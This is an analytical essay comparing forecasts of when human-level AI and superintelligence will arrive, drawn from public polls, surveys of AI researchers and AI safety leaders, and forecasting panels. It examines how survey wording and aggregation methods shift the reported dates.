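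In 2005, Quiggin accepted that computers would keep improving quickly but doubted that everything else would follow. He argued that progress outside computing and communications had become very slow. Americans spent more time in their cars than a generation earlier, and recent biotechnology had produced nothing to compare with penicillin or the Pill. His copy of Kurzweil's book had taken six weeks to arrive from the United States, about as long as it would have taken by steamship in his great-grandfather's day. Believers in the Singularity often give the weak reply that slow cars won't matter once people can upload their minds and travel at the speed of light, which assumes the very technologies Quiggin doubts.

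Quiggin's main argument is about the elasticity of demand for computation, meaning how much more of it people buy when its price falls. If the price halves and people buy more than twice as much, computing takes up a growing share of the economy, and more of the economy grows at the speed of the computer industry. His example is communications, where productivity growth jumped from 4% or 5% a year to about 70% around 1990 as the industry went digital. If people buy less than twice as much, computing's share shrinks until it is practically free and adds almost nothing to growth, while the rest of the economy grows as usual. In 2005 he thought demand was slightly above the doubling threshold. He wasn't convinced that the Singularity was near, but he wouldn't rule out unprecedented growth and thought even a small chance of it was worth planning for.

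In October, Quiggin (2026) republished the review in *The Singularity has been postponed* because he felt it already contained the analysis economists need for the current debate about AI and growth. In the new subtitle, he jokes that superhuman AI, like fusion power, is 20 years away. But the elasticity argument is about what happens after computation becomes cheap, so it gives no reason to expect human-level AI in 2046 rather than 2029. If anything, the rush of money into AI suggests that demand is well within the range that would produce explosive growth, at least for now.

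Quiggin also considered problems like weather forecasting, where each improvement of the same size takes several times as much computation as the one before. (He called these problems "polynomial" and acknowledged the mistake when a reader pointed out that exponential growth outruns any polynomial.) If intelligence works like that, exponential growth in computation produces only steady progress. A billion times humanity's computing power is about 30 doublings. If each doubling adds the same modest amount of ability, machines with that much power could be much smarter than people but nowhere near a billion times smarter. In his 2005 argument, Kurzweil treats a billion times the computation as a billion times the intelligence, and he gives no evidence that the two grow in proportion.

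## What does the public expect?

In the summer of 2023, researchers asked Americans to guess when the first superintelligence would be created. The median answer was five years, or about 2028, a year before Kurzweil expects even human-level AI. In the spring of 2026, the median answer from another public sample was that AI wouldn't reliably complete a day's worth of software work until 2037, though any superintelligence could do that easily. These answers conflict, probably because most people have no settled view of the date and so their answers depend heavily on how the question is worded.

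### Two years to AGI, five to superintelligence

The five-year figure comes from the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which the Sentience Institute, a nonprofit research group, has run in the United States since 2021. *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) reports on the one-time supplement that contained the date questions. Between May and July 2023, the researchers surveyed 1,099 adults from commercial panels run by Ipsos, Dynata, Disqo and others, and weighted the answers to match the census on age, gender, region, ethnicity, education and income. The sample already resembled the country closely on those six measures, so it needed very little weighting (its effective size after weighting was 1,082). People who sign up to answer surveys may still differ in other ways from people who don't.

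Respondents gave their own number of years in answer to questions that began "If you had to guess, how many years from now" and covered the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), the first human-level AI and the first artificial superintelligence. The Sentience Institute reports median answers of two years for AGI and five years for both human-level AI and superintelligence, which means roughly 2025 and 2028. By most definitions of AGI, 2025 has already turned out to be too early.

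Pauketat and colleagues defined "robots/AIs", "large language models" and "sentience" for respondents, but deliberately left the three milestones undefined. The Sentience Institute wanted a baseline of what the public understands by the milestone terms, and points out that experts don't agree on definitions either. That is a reasonable aim for a study of attitudes, but leaving the terms undefined makes the answers very hard to use as forecasts, because nobody knows what each respondent took them to mean.

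The medians suggest that people didn't have the usual meanings in mind. As usually defined, AGI is at least as hard to build as human-level AI, but the public expected it three years earlier. The Sentience Institute takes this to mean that Americans expect AI to become general first and to reach human and superhuman levels soon afterwards. Another explanation is that "general" sounds less impressive than "human-level" to someone who doesn't know the term. An earlier question in the same survey may have encouraged this reading, since it asked about banning "artificial general intelligence that is smarter than humans", which implies that AGI isn't normally smarter than humans. The equal medians for human-level AI and superintelligence are also ambiguous. Some people may expect superintelligence to follow human-level AI almost at once, while others may have taken both terms to mean "very clever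 AI".

The medians also exclude everyone who answered that the milestone would never happen, as Müller and Bostrom's did. If a third of a sample says never, and those people count as later than any date, the median for the whole sample is the 75th percentile of the dates that the others gave (0.5 ÷ 0.67 ≈ 0.75), which could easily be decades later. The five-year median in AIMS therefore describes only the Americans who expected superintelligence at all, not all Americans.

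The Sentience Institute has surveyed the public again since, but its later reports contain no newer medians for AGI or superintelligence. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, cover a wave from November and December 2024, but the two open-ended forecasting questions they list are about when AIs will be sentient and when their welfare will become an important social issue. Pauketat (2026), in *2025 End of Year Summary*, mentions another wave and another supplement in 2025 but gives no forecast dates from either.

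The report on the 2024 wave repeats that the public expects general intelligence and superintelligence "within 2–5 years". That estimate comes from survey answers given in 2023, so it means 2025 to 2028.

### Surveys that defined the milestone

An older American survey did define its term, and the public still gave early dates. *High-level machine intelligence* reports a 2018 survey of 2,000 adults by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. The survey defined high-level machine intelligence as machines that can do "almost all tasks that are economically relevant today better than the median human", and told people to ignore jobs that law or custom restricts to humans, such as serving on a jury. This definition is harder to meet than Müller and Bostrom's and easier than ESPAI's.

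Respondents estimated the chance that such machines would exist within 10, 20 and 50 years. The median answers were 54% by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068. Respondents disagreed widely about 2028, with a quarter putting the chance at 30% or less and another quarter at 70% or more. GovAI also fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The average reached 50% in 2026, compared with 2061 when the same method was applied to AI researchers' answers from 2016.

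GovAI thought the definitions did not explain the 35-year gap, partly because the gap was so large and partly because a July 2017 pilot survey also produced early dates. GovAI says the pilot used the researchers' own definition, but the wording it quotes is about computers with "the intelligence of an average human being", which is very different from outperforming workers at every task. The pilot therefore doesn't show that the public would give early dates for the researchers' milestone.

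Matching an average person should be easier than beating the median person at almost every task, so people should have thought it more likely. But they gave it a 44% chance within ten years, compared with 54% for the harder milestone a year later. The comparison is rough because the samples were different (the pilot recruited people on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks). Still, people seem to have paid little attention to the definition even when they had one.

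Swedes were far more sceptical. Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025), in *When Will AI Transform Society?*, invited a random sample of 4,046 adults to answer online or on paper between June and October 2024, and 1,026 did. The researchers asked whether AI would lead to computers or robots that could do all types of jobs as well as humans. Only those who said yes chose a range of years. Of the people who answered, 71.6% said it would never happen, and 13% expected it within ten years.

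The same survey had a question about superintelligence, but only the kind that escapes human control. 66.1% said this would never happen, 9.5% expected it within ten years and 10.8% thought it would take more than twenty. A "never" is hard to interpret because it could come from someone who expects superintelligence but thinks people will control it. Still, more Swedes expected uncontrollable superintelligence than expected machines that could do every job. Superintelligence could arrive without such machines, since many jobs need a body, but people may also find it easier to imagine than a robot that does manual work.

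The Swedish medians are about 11 years for all jobs and 15 years for uncontrollable superintelligence, or roughly 2035 and 2039, if "never" answers are excluded, as in AIMS. Both medians become "never" when those answers are included.

### Later than the experts on software

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeatedly surveys experts, the public and superforecasters, who are people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked when an AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The public's median answer was 2037, compared with 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

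The public's forecast was close to the experts' on one question. Panelists predicted the length of the longest tasks that AI would complete at the same success rate by the end of 2026. The record at the time was 1.5 hours. The public predicted 3 hours, the experts 3.4 and the superforecasters 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes, so AI passed the public's figure for December more than seven months early.

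The public's two answers fit together badly. Going from 1.5 hours to 3 is one doubling, and they expected it within about eight months. Going from 3 hours to 8 is less than one and a half doublings, and they expected it to take another eleven years. An obvious suspicion is that people underestimate exponential growth, but that isn't enough to explain it. Even if AI gained the same 1.5 hours every eight months, in a straight line, it would reach eight hours in 2029. The public's median implies that progress almost stops after 2026. (Some caution is in order, because the person with the median answer to one question need not be the person with the median answer to the other.)

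Recent models already finish week-long tasks about half the time, so 2037 now looks much too late, even though an 80% success rate is harder to reach.

LEAP's public sample also expects slower change than its experts on other defined questions. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), summarising earlier results, reports that the public expected generative AI to assist with 10% of American work hours by 2030, while experts expected 18%. In the 2026 wave, the Forecasting Research Institute asked where AI would rank by 2040 on a ten-point scale of technologies, with credit cards at 7 and electricity at 8. The public's average was 7.25, almost unchanged from the previous summer, and the experts' was 8.06.

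### Why early for one and late for the other?

A superintelligence can do eight-hour software tasks by definition. In the notation used for timelines earlier, this means that for every year y

F(y) for superintelligence ≤ F(y) for eight-hour software tasks.

A consistent forecaster's median date for superintelligence therefore cannot be earlier than their median for the software tasks. The public's median for superintelligence is 2028, nine years before its median of 2037 for the software tasks.

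The surveys asked different people, so no one person has to be inconsistent. LEAP's public group is also reweighted to match the population, but it consists largely of especially engaged participants in earlier research, who may be more careful than an ordinary panel. The choice of panel can matter a lot. When Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis put the same questions to two American samples in 2024, the samples differed significantly on 82% of them. The three years between the surveys don't help explain the difference, because AI improved enormously in that time, which should have made people's dates earlier.

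The surveys also differed in what they asked for:

| Survey | Milestone | Form of the answer | Public's median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GovAI, 2018 | Machines beat the median human at almost all economically relevant tasks | Chance within 10, 20 and 50 years | 54% by 2028 |
| AIMS, 2023 | Superintelligence, undefined | Number of years | 2028, without "never" |
| Fors Connolly and colleagues, 2024 | Machines do all jobs as well as humans | Yes or no, then a range of years | Never |
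| LEAP, 2026 | AI completes eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time | Date with a 50% chance | 2037 |

Vague terms are the most popular explanation for the early dates, and they surely matter in AIMS. In its 2024 wave, 17% of the representative sample believed that sentient robots or AIs already existed, and 48% reported no experience with robots or AIs. Someone who thinks today's chatbots have feelings may not think superintelligence is far off. But vague terms can't fully explain the early dates, because GovAI's 2018 survey gave a demanding definition and still got a date of 2026. If definitions alone made people cautious, those answers should resemble the Swedish ones.

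The form of the answer probably matters at least as much. A person with no idea whether something will happen within ten years may well say "fifty-fifty", which would put the median about ten years away. GovAI's 54% after ten years and the pilot's 44% are close enough to 50% to suggest this kind of guessing. If GovAI had started with 20 years instead, the median date might have been a decade later. The Swedish researchers began with a yes-or-no question, which lets a doubtful person say no without thinking about dates. Fors Connolly and colleagues suspect that their wording made people more sceptical, since AI researchers also give much later dates when asked about automating all occupations.

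People often answer in round numbers, and "five years" is one, but rounding explains less. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports how the public and AI researchers guessed at other people's forecasts about AI that has experiences of its own. The public's median guesses were 2035 for what researchers would say and 2050 for what the public would say, and the quartiles were 2030, 2050 and 2070. When respondents gave a probability instead, three of the four medians across the two groups were exactly 50%. But rounding can move a date in either direction, and usually by a few years at most, so it might turn seven years into five but not fourteen.

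News coverage alone doesn't explain the differences between surveys. It may have contributed to the early dates in 2023, since ChatGPT had come out the previous November and GPT-4 in March, and thousands of people had signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Respondents were also asked about extinction and AI safety before they were asked for dates, which may have made powerful AI feel closer. But Americans had already given early dates in 2018, and Swedes gave late ones in 2024, when chatbots were everywhere. Coverage hadn't dried up before LEAP's 2037 estimate either. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reports that 64% of Americans held that view in October 2026, up from 49% in the 2023 AIMS survey, although the two polls aren't strictly comparable. People can feel that AI is moving too fast and still doubt that it will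 do a programmer's job within the next decade.

The remaining possibility is that people hadn't thought much about the question. The AIMS supplement had more than a hundred items, three of them about these dates, and the wording "if you had to guess" encourages quick answers. By contrast, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that LEAP's experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and wrote over 460,000 words of reasons. Lack of reflection wouldn't by itself make answers too early or too late, but it would make them easily swayed. That fits the evidence better than a public that is simply optimistic or sceptical.

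People who know more about AI don't consistently give earlier or later dates than others. In GovAI's survey, the 195 people with computer science or engineering degrees gave somewhat lower chances than everyone else, most noticeably for 2068 (73% against 88%). Among Swedes who expected uncontrollable superintelligence, those who rated their knowledge of AI higher gave slightly later dates (a correlation of only 0.14), but there was no such pattern for machines that do every job. In LEAP, experts gave earlier predictions than the public.

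A better test would be to ask the same people about both superintelligence and the software tasks, and give only half of them a definition. If the half with a definition still expected superintelligence to come first, vague terms would be a weak explanation for that answer.

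## What do AI researchers expect?

The date people usually quote for AI researchers is 2047. In the October 2023 round of ESPAI, the combined answers of 2,778 researchers gave a 50% chance that by then machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The previous round's estimate was 2060. But the 2023 answers also produce dates as early as 2040 and as late as 2116, depending on how the question is worded and how an analyst combines the replies. They are better evidence of how opinion has moved, and how widely researchers disagree, than of any particular year.

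### Before ESPAI

Most of the early polls surveyed people attending a conference on the subject. Müller and Bostrom describe two. At a 2009 conference on AGI, 21 participants gave dates by which they saw a 50% chance of AI reaching three milestones. The results were 2030 for passing a nine-year-old's school exams, 2040 for passing a Turing test, and 2045 for doing Nobel-worthy research. At another conference in 2011, 35 people gave a median estimate of 2050 for human-level machine intelligence.

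Müller and Bostrom's own survey of 2012 and 2013, which gave a median estimate of 2040 for a machine that can do most professions, reached a wider group. Overall, 31% replied, but the people keenest on AGI were the most likely to reply. The response rate was 65% among participants at the AGI conferences, 49% among the philosophers and theorists, 29% among the most-cited authors and 10% among the Greek researchers. The first two groups had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom organised or hosted, so they knew who was running the survey.

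Before asking for dates, Müller and Bostrom asked which research approaches would contribute most to HLMI, partly to make people think about what it would take. Respondents could choose several. Cognitive science came first, with 48%. About 40% chose neural networks, 37% faster hardware and 36% large datasets, the three that together produced the AI systems of the 2020s. The approaches people chose had no relevant correlation with the dates they gave. That is a little worrying, because people who based their dates on how they thought HLMI would be built should give different dates for different approaches.

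In 2016, Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, quoted Bostrom's 1998 definition of superintelligence to 193 senior researchers, all Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, and asked when they thought we would achieve it. Of the 80 who replied (41%), none chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never.

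Etzioni took this as evidence that experts did not expect superintelligence soon. But "more than 25 years" could mean 2042 or 2500. A typical respondent to Müller and Bostrom's survey, who expected HLMI around 2040 and superintelligence some time later, would have chosen the same answer. The two surveys' results are therefore much closer than their headlines suggested. Both are now mainly of historical interest, since nearly all the responses predate large language models.

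### Who answers ESPAI?

AI Impacts and its collaborators have put almost identical questions to AI researchers since 2016, which makes ESPAI the best record of how their expectations have changed. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report the 2022 and 2023 rounds and compare them with the first:

| Round | Respondents | Response rate | 50% date, all tasks (HLMI) | 50% date, all occupations |
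| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

None of these forecasts gives a date for superintelligence. In 2023 the median respondent gave only a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of HLMI.

For the 2023 round, AI Impacts collected the names of everyone who had published the year before at six leading venues and found working email addresses for 18,459 of them. Based on a pilot with two groups of 1,003 people, only one of which was offered money, the team decided to pay every respondent $50. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, to keep strong opinions about AI risk from affecting who replied.

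The survey's 15% response rate is normal for its size, though a normal rate can still produce a skewed sample. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, which Katja Grace wrote in October 2025, cites an analysis of 199 surveys. Their median response rate was 26%, but the expected rate for a survey sent to more than 20,000 people was only about 10%.

Comparing respondents with people who didn't reply is more useful. Women replied at about 66% of the average rate and authors with more than 1,000 citations at 69%, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). People with a first degree from Asia replied at 84% of the average rate and expected HLMI earlier than others, so a perfectly representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date.

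No such check can show whether researchers who find the subject silly are less likely to respond. Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys of this kind may attract researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve. Müller and Bostrom's survey was partly a poll of enthusiasts, but ESPAI was not, since only 10.3% of its respondents called the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines a particular interest. This is also a weakness, because many of the others may have been thinking about the date for the first time.

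### The 13-year jump

The HLMI date moved by 13 years between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, after moving by one year between 2016 and 2022. The larger sample doesn't seem to explain the change, since researchers from the four newly added venues answered much like those from the original two. Grace and colleagues also tested the change among respondents who gave years rather than probabilities, and found that a difference that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.0001).

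The release of ChatGPT between the two rounds, followed by GPT-4, probably explains the shift, but the researchers' forecasts for specific tasks moved surprisingly little. ESPAI also asks when AI will be able to do particular things, such as folding laundry or writing a good high school history essay. For the 32 tasks in both rounds, the expected date moved one year earlier on average, and for 11 of them it moved later.

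Part of the contrast arises because the same proportional change moves a distant date by more years than a near one. The expected wait for HLMI fell by roughly a third, from about 37 years to about 24. If every wait had fallen by a third, a task that looked ten years away in 2022 would have moved earlier by about two years, but the actual shift was half that. Researchers seem to have become more optimistic about AI in general than about the individual tasks it would have to learn.

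The forecasts for full automation of labour are even less steady. Between 2016 and 2022, the predicted date moved 28 years later, while the HLMI date hardly changed. The full-automation date then moved 48 years earlier in little more than a year. No obvious news about AI before 2022 would justify delaying the automation of jobs by a generation without affecting the automation of tasks.

### How three answers become a date

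Nobody in the survey had to answer "2047", or any single year. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Someone might say, for instance, that HLMI has a 10% chance of arriving within 5 years, a 50% chance within 20 and a 90% chance within 50. (Those were in fact the median answers in 2023 among people who got the question in that form.)

AI Impacts then fits a smooth curve to each person's three points. It uses the gamma distribution, a family of curves that start at zero in the year of the survey and can have a long tail into the future. A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, so it can pass exactly through two points but usually not through three. The software picks the curve F that makes the total squared error as small as possible:

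(p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))²

where p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the respondent's probabilities and t₁, t₂ and t₃ the matching numbers of years. Finally, AI Impacts averages everyone's curves, year by year. The date in the headlines is the year in which this average curve reaches 50%.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 data to see which choices in the analysis matter. Replacing the gamma curves with ones that pass through all three points barely changed the combined result, since most of the original fits were acceptable. Individual fits could still be poor. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which removed nearly all of that respondent's doubt.

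Combining the curves matters much more. Suppose there are only three researchers, Ada, Ben and Cleo, who give these chances that HLMI will have arrived:

| | By 2030 | By 2040 | By 2050 | By 2060 | By 2070 | By 2090 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ada | 70% | 95% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Ben | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 95% |
| Cleo | 0% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 45% |
| Average | 23% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% |
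| Median | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 95% |

The average reaches 50% in 2050 and the median in about 2055. The gap is much wider at low and high probabilities. The average passes 20% before 2030 because Ada is so confident, while the median reaches 20% in 2040. The median reaches 80% in 2070, but the average doesn't reach it until 2090 because Cleo is so doubtful.

Adamczewski finds the same pattern in the real data. The median starts below the average and later overtakes it, so it gives later dates for low probabilities and earlier dates for high ones. Near 50% the two methods give very similar years, so 2047 doesn't depend much on the choice of method, but the dates for low and high probabilities do. With averaging, the curve for all occupations doesn't reach 80% until 2843, because a large group of researchers still puts the chance near zero for dates long after another large group considers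 it almost certain.

The mean of the predicted years is not useful here, because very late answers distort it far more than they did in Müller and Bostrom's survey. On average, respondents put a 50% chance of full automation about 784,000 years away.

Neither the average nor the median is simply correct. The average gives the right probability for someone who picks one researcher at random and adopts that person's beliefs, so it takes into account the chance that Ada is right. The median is the middle opinion, which in the example is just Ben's. Adamczewski prefers the median, mostly for mathematical convenience, and has very low confidence that it is an improvement. Anyone who cares mainly about the risk of an early arrival has a good reason to prefer the average.

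### Asking for a year or for a chance

AI Impacts randomly gives half the respondents fixed probabilities and asks for years ("when will there be a 50% chance?"). It gives the other half fixed years and asks for probabilities ("how likely is it within 20 years?"). Someone with a settled view should give answers that lie on the same curve either way, but in all three rounds, the answers from people asked for probabilities implied later dates. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found a 50% chance of HLMI in 17 years (2040) among people asked for years, and in 34 years (2057) among people asked for probabilities. Combining the two groups gives 2047.

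The raw answers, which Adamczewski tabulates, show the effect without any curve fitting. These are the medians for 2023:

| Question | When asked for the year with a 50% chance | When asked for the chance within 20 years | When asked about a later date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All tasks (HLMI) | 20 years | 30% | 50% within 40 years |
| All occupations | 70 years | 2% | 10% within 50 years |

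The typical researcher gives HLMI either a 50% or a 30% chance by 2043, depending on whether the survey asks for a year or a probability. The same effect appears in forecasts for a single job. When AI Impacts asked for the chance that a machine could replace a retail salesperson by 2043, the median answer was 50%. When it asked instead for the year in which that chance would reach 50%, about 85% of respondents gave 2043 or earlier.

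One likely reason is that asking for the year with a 90% chance implies that the chance will reach 90% at some point. A sceptic has to write an absurdly large number to disagree, which most people don't like doing, although the average of 784,000 years shows that some do. A sceptic who is asked for a percentage can enter zero. That would mean the later dates are closer to what respondents believe. But people who aren't used to probabilities may pick a small percentage just to express caution, without noticing that it pushes their 50% date decades into the future. The data can't show which explanation is right.

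Researchers' median estimate of the chance of HLMI within ten years was 10%. They don't seem to default to "fifty-fifty" when asked about something ten years away, as the American public may have done in 2018.

### All tasks or all occupations?

The difference between tasks and occupations is larger still. HLMI covers every task, while full automation of labour means that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions concern what is feasible, not what employers adopt, and both exclude roles such as jury service.

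Occupations are made up of tasks, so full automation should come no later than HLMI, yet researchers put it more than sixty years later in all three rounds. Different people answered the two questions (1,714 and 774 in 2023), but AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so differences between the groups shouldn't explain a 69-year gap.

The questions also differ in that only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. This can't account for much of the gap unless researchers are extremely pessimistic about disruption. In Adamczewski's rerun of the original method, the curve for occupations reaches only 20% in 2051, when the curve for tasks has passed 50%. For the risk of disruption alone to lower the chance from at least 50% to 20%, researchers would have to put the chance of a major disruption to science by 2051 at 60% or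 more.

The questions that came first probably mattered more. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents answered questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated and estimated when that would happen. After this, they would have had a specific job in mind, perhaps priest or plumber, when they read "all occupations". The phrase "every task" is more abstract, and a machine-learning researcher may well read it as "the kind of task I give to computers".

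If that is what happened, the respondents who gave the later date were more careful in one respect, because they had at least thought about the hardest cases. But focusing on one occupation that is hard to automate can also make people overestimate how long everything will take. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what explains the gap.

Articles that report a date from the survey usually give only the one for HLMI. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 results. Of the seven that reported either date, six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both. "AI researchers expect human-level AI by 2047" is accurate but incomplete, because someone with different preconceptions could cite the same survey's full automation date of 2116.

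### Can anyone trust a single year?

These dates all come from the same three weeks of October 2023:

| What researchers answered | Way of combining the answers | 50% date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All tasks, asked for a year | Average of curves | 2040 |
| Progress so far in their own area | Median of extrapolations | 2042, for that area only |
| All tasks, both forms | Average of curves | 2047 |
| All tasks, asked for a chance | Average of curves | 2057 |
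| Tasks and occupations pooled equally | Median of curves | 2073 |
| All occupations, both forms | Average of curves | 2116 |

The 2042 estimate is extrapolated from past progress and is not a 50% date. Researchers estimated how much of the way to human-level performance their own area had covered since they started working in it. If an area covered a third of the distance in ten years, it needs another twenty at the same pace. The median projection was 19 years. This is reassuringly close to the direct answers for HLMI, but the method assumes a constant pace, and 60% of respondents said that progress had been faster in the second half of their careers, compared with only 17% who said it had been faster in the first half.

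Adamczewski gets 2073 by treating the questions about tasks and occupations as two wordings of one question. Instead of that single year, he recommends quoting two points on the curve, a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This is clearly better, but these points also depend on his choices. The original method, applied to the HLMI question alone, puts the 20% point in 2031. For anyone preparing for an early arrival, the difference between 2031 and 2048 matters more than the argument about the 50% date.

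Researchers disagree more than even a range drawn from the combined curve shows. The middle half of Adamczewski's pooled respondents put the chance of automation by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%. The charts in the original papers can make researchers seem to agree because they show a narrow band around the average. That band shows how precisely the survey measured the average, and it narrowed in 2023 because more people took part, not because they agreed more. Adamczewski notes that a band containing 95% of the individual forecasts would cover almost the whole chart.

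I would put much more weight on how the dates changed between rounds than on the dates themselves, including 2047, because any bias from the wording should be roughly the same each time. Both the tasks date and the occupations date moved substantially earlier between 2022 and 2023. Even the more cautious half of the 2023 sample expected HLMI in 34 years, a shorter wait than the 2022 sample as a whole expected.

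The figures are also getting old. The predicted date moved 13 years earlier in a little over a year, so three more years of faster progress could have moved it a good deal further. The same researchers' predictions about mathematics have already proved far too cautious. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024, but it also predates the AI agents that now finish week-long software tasks.

### What people who work on AI safety expect

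A more recent survey gives a much earlier date. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports the answers of 59 people who attended the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small event for people who lead work on risks to humanity's survival. In February 2026 the organisers asked them for the year by which there was a 50% chance of AGI. The median answer was 2033, and the middle half of the answers ran from 2031 to 2036. Of the answers, 22% were 2030 or earlier and 73% were 2035 or earlier. Forty-eight of the attendees also gave a year for a 25% chance, and the median was 2030.

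Under the organisers' demanding definition, AGI had to be able to fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than people, whether or not anyone adopted it. This is much closer to ESPAI's question about occupations, for which the forecast date was 2116, than to most definitions of AGI.

The missing 10% may explain part of the difference, since it consists of the occupations hardest to automate, which ESPAI's respondents had just been thinking about. Two more years of progress must have mattered too. But wording is unlikely to explain most of the difference. Several of the safety leaders said that manual jobs had pushed their dates back, and one put the delay at only one to three years. People who think robots will catch up with office software that quickly really disagree with researchers who don't expect the last jobs to be automated until the next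 century.

The sample is also highly selective. One reader commented under the results that people who think AGI is far away are less likely to see AI safety as urgent, and so less likely to lead an AI safety organisation. People who worry mainly about the harms of present-day AI tend to call themselves AI ethicists and would be unlikely to attend a summit on existential security. Another commenter objected that the guest list favoured one cluster of opinion even within AI safety, and guessed that this cluster represented about 30% of the field's thinking. The organiser accepted that the event had a particular focus but said participants still held a wide range of views.

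The 59 safety leaders did give a narrow range of dates, with none putting the 50% date later than 2045. In ESPAI, at least 15% of the researchers asked for a year put HLMI at least 50 years away, in 2073 or later. The safety leaders have probably thought about the question far longer than the average conference author, which is a reason to take their arguments seriously. Their agreement with one another is weaker evidence, because someone who expected AGI in 2090 would probably not have gone into AI safety.

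## What do professional forecasters and prediction platforms expect?

In the spring of 2026, the median expert on the LEAP panel put AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives this century. The median superforecaster said 2047. A few months later, the median forecast on Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, was November 2030. The experts and Metaculus users were predicting quite different events, and neither event was superintelligence.

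### Who is on the panel?

The Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and plans to survey its members every month until 2028. The paper *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* describes 339 experts: 119 work on AI policy, 76 are computer scientists, 76 work in the AI industry and 68 are economists. Only 20 of the industry members work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The institute also recruited 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

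LEAP can track the same people across waves, which ESPAI can't do because it uses separate samples. LEAP also mixes distant questions with ones that will have answers within a year or two, so the institute can eventually learn which panelists forecast well.

The first three waves showed almost no sign that the economists were more sceptical than the industry staff. The institute compared the expert groups with one another 408 times and found a statistically significant difference in 32 comparisons (7.8%). Chance alone would produce about 5%.

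The AGI dates come from Wave 8, the April and May 2026 survey that also covered eight-hour software tasks and AI's rank on the ten-point scale of technologies. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, among people who had also ranked AI the previous summer, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89. The experts' average moved about half as far and is still higher, but the superforecasters gave earlier median dates for both AGI and the software tasks.

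Level 10 on that scale, a "technology of the epoch" comparable to the rise of humans, is probably the closest LEAP has come to a question about superintelligence. The experts on average gave AI an 11% chance of reaching level 10 by 2040, and the superforecasters gave it 8.5%.

### If AGI arrives, and if the panel agrees

For Wave 8, the institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

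Panelists then estimated the chance that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree that such a system exists, and the year this will happen if it does. The median expert gave an 80% chance. If it does happen, the median expert's median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

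The years are conditional forecasts. They describe only those futures in which agreement comes before 2100, and leave out the 20% in which it comes later or never. To get the overall chance for any year y before 2100, the two answers have to be multiplied:

F(y) = chance of arrival before 2100 × chance of arrival by y, if it arrives before 2100.

| By the end of | If AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall |
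| --- | --- | --- |
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

So "experts expect AGI by 2050" is wrong, since on these figures they consider it more likely than not that 2050 will pass without it. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 62.5%. That falls halfway between 2050 and 2065, in about 2057. (This treats the median answers as if one person had given them all, so it is only approximate.)

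Removing the latest arrivals makes the date look earlier, as in the surveys that left out "never" answers, and a strong enough condition can make it look very early. Someone who gives AGI a 5% chance this century, but thinks it will come in the 2030s if it comes at all, would report a median year in the 2030s when asked to assume it arrives this century.

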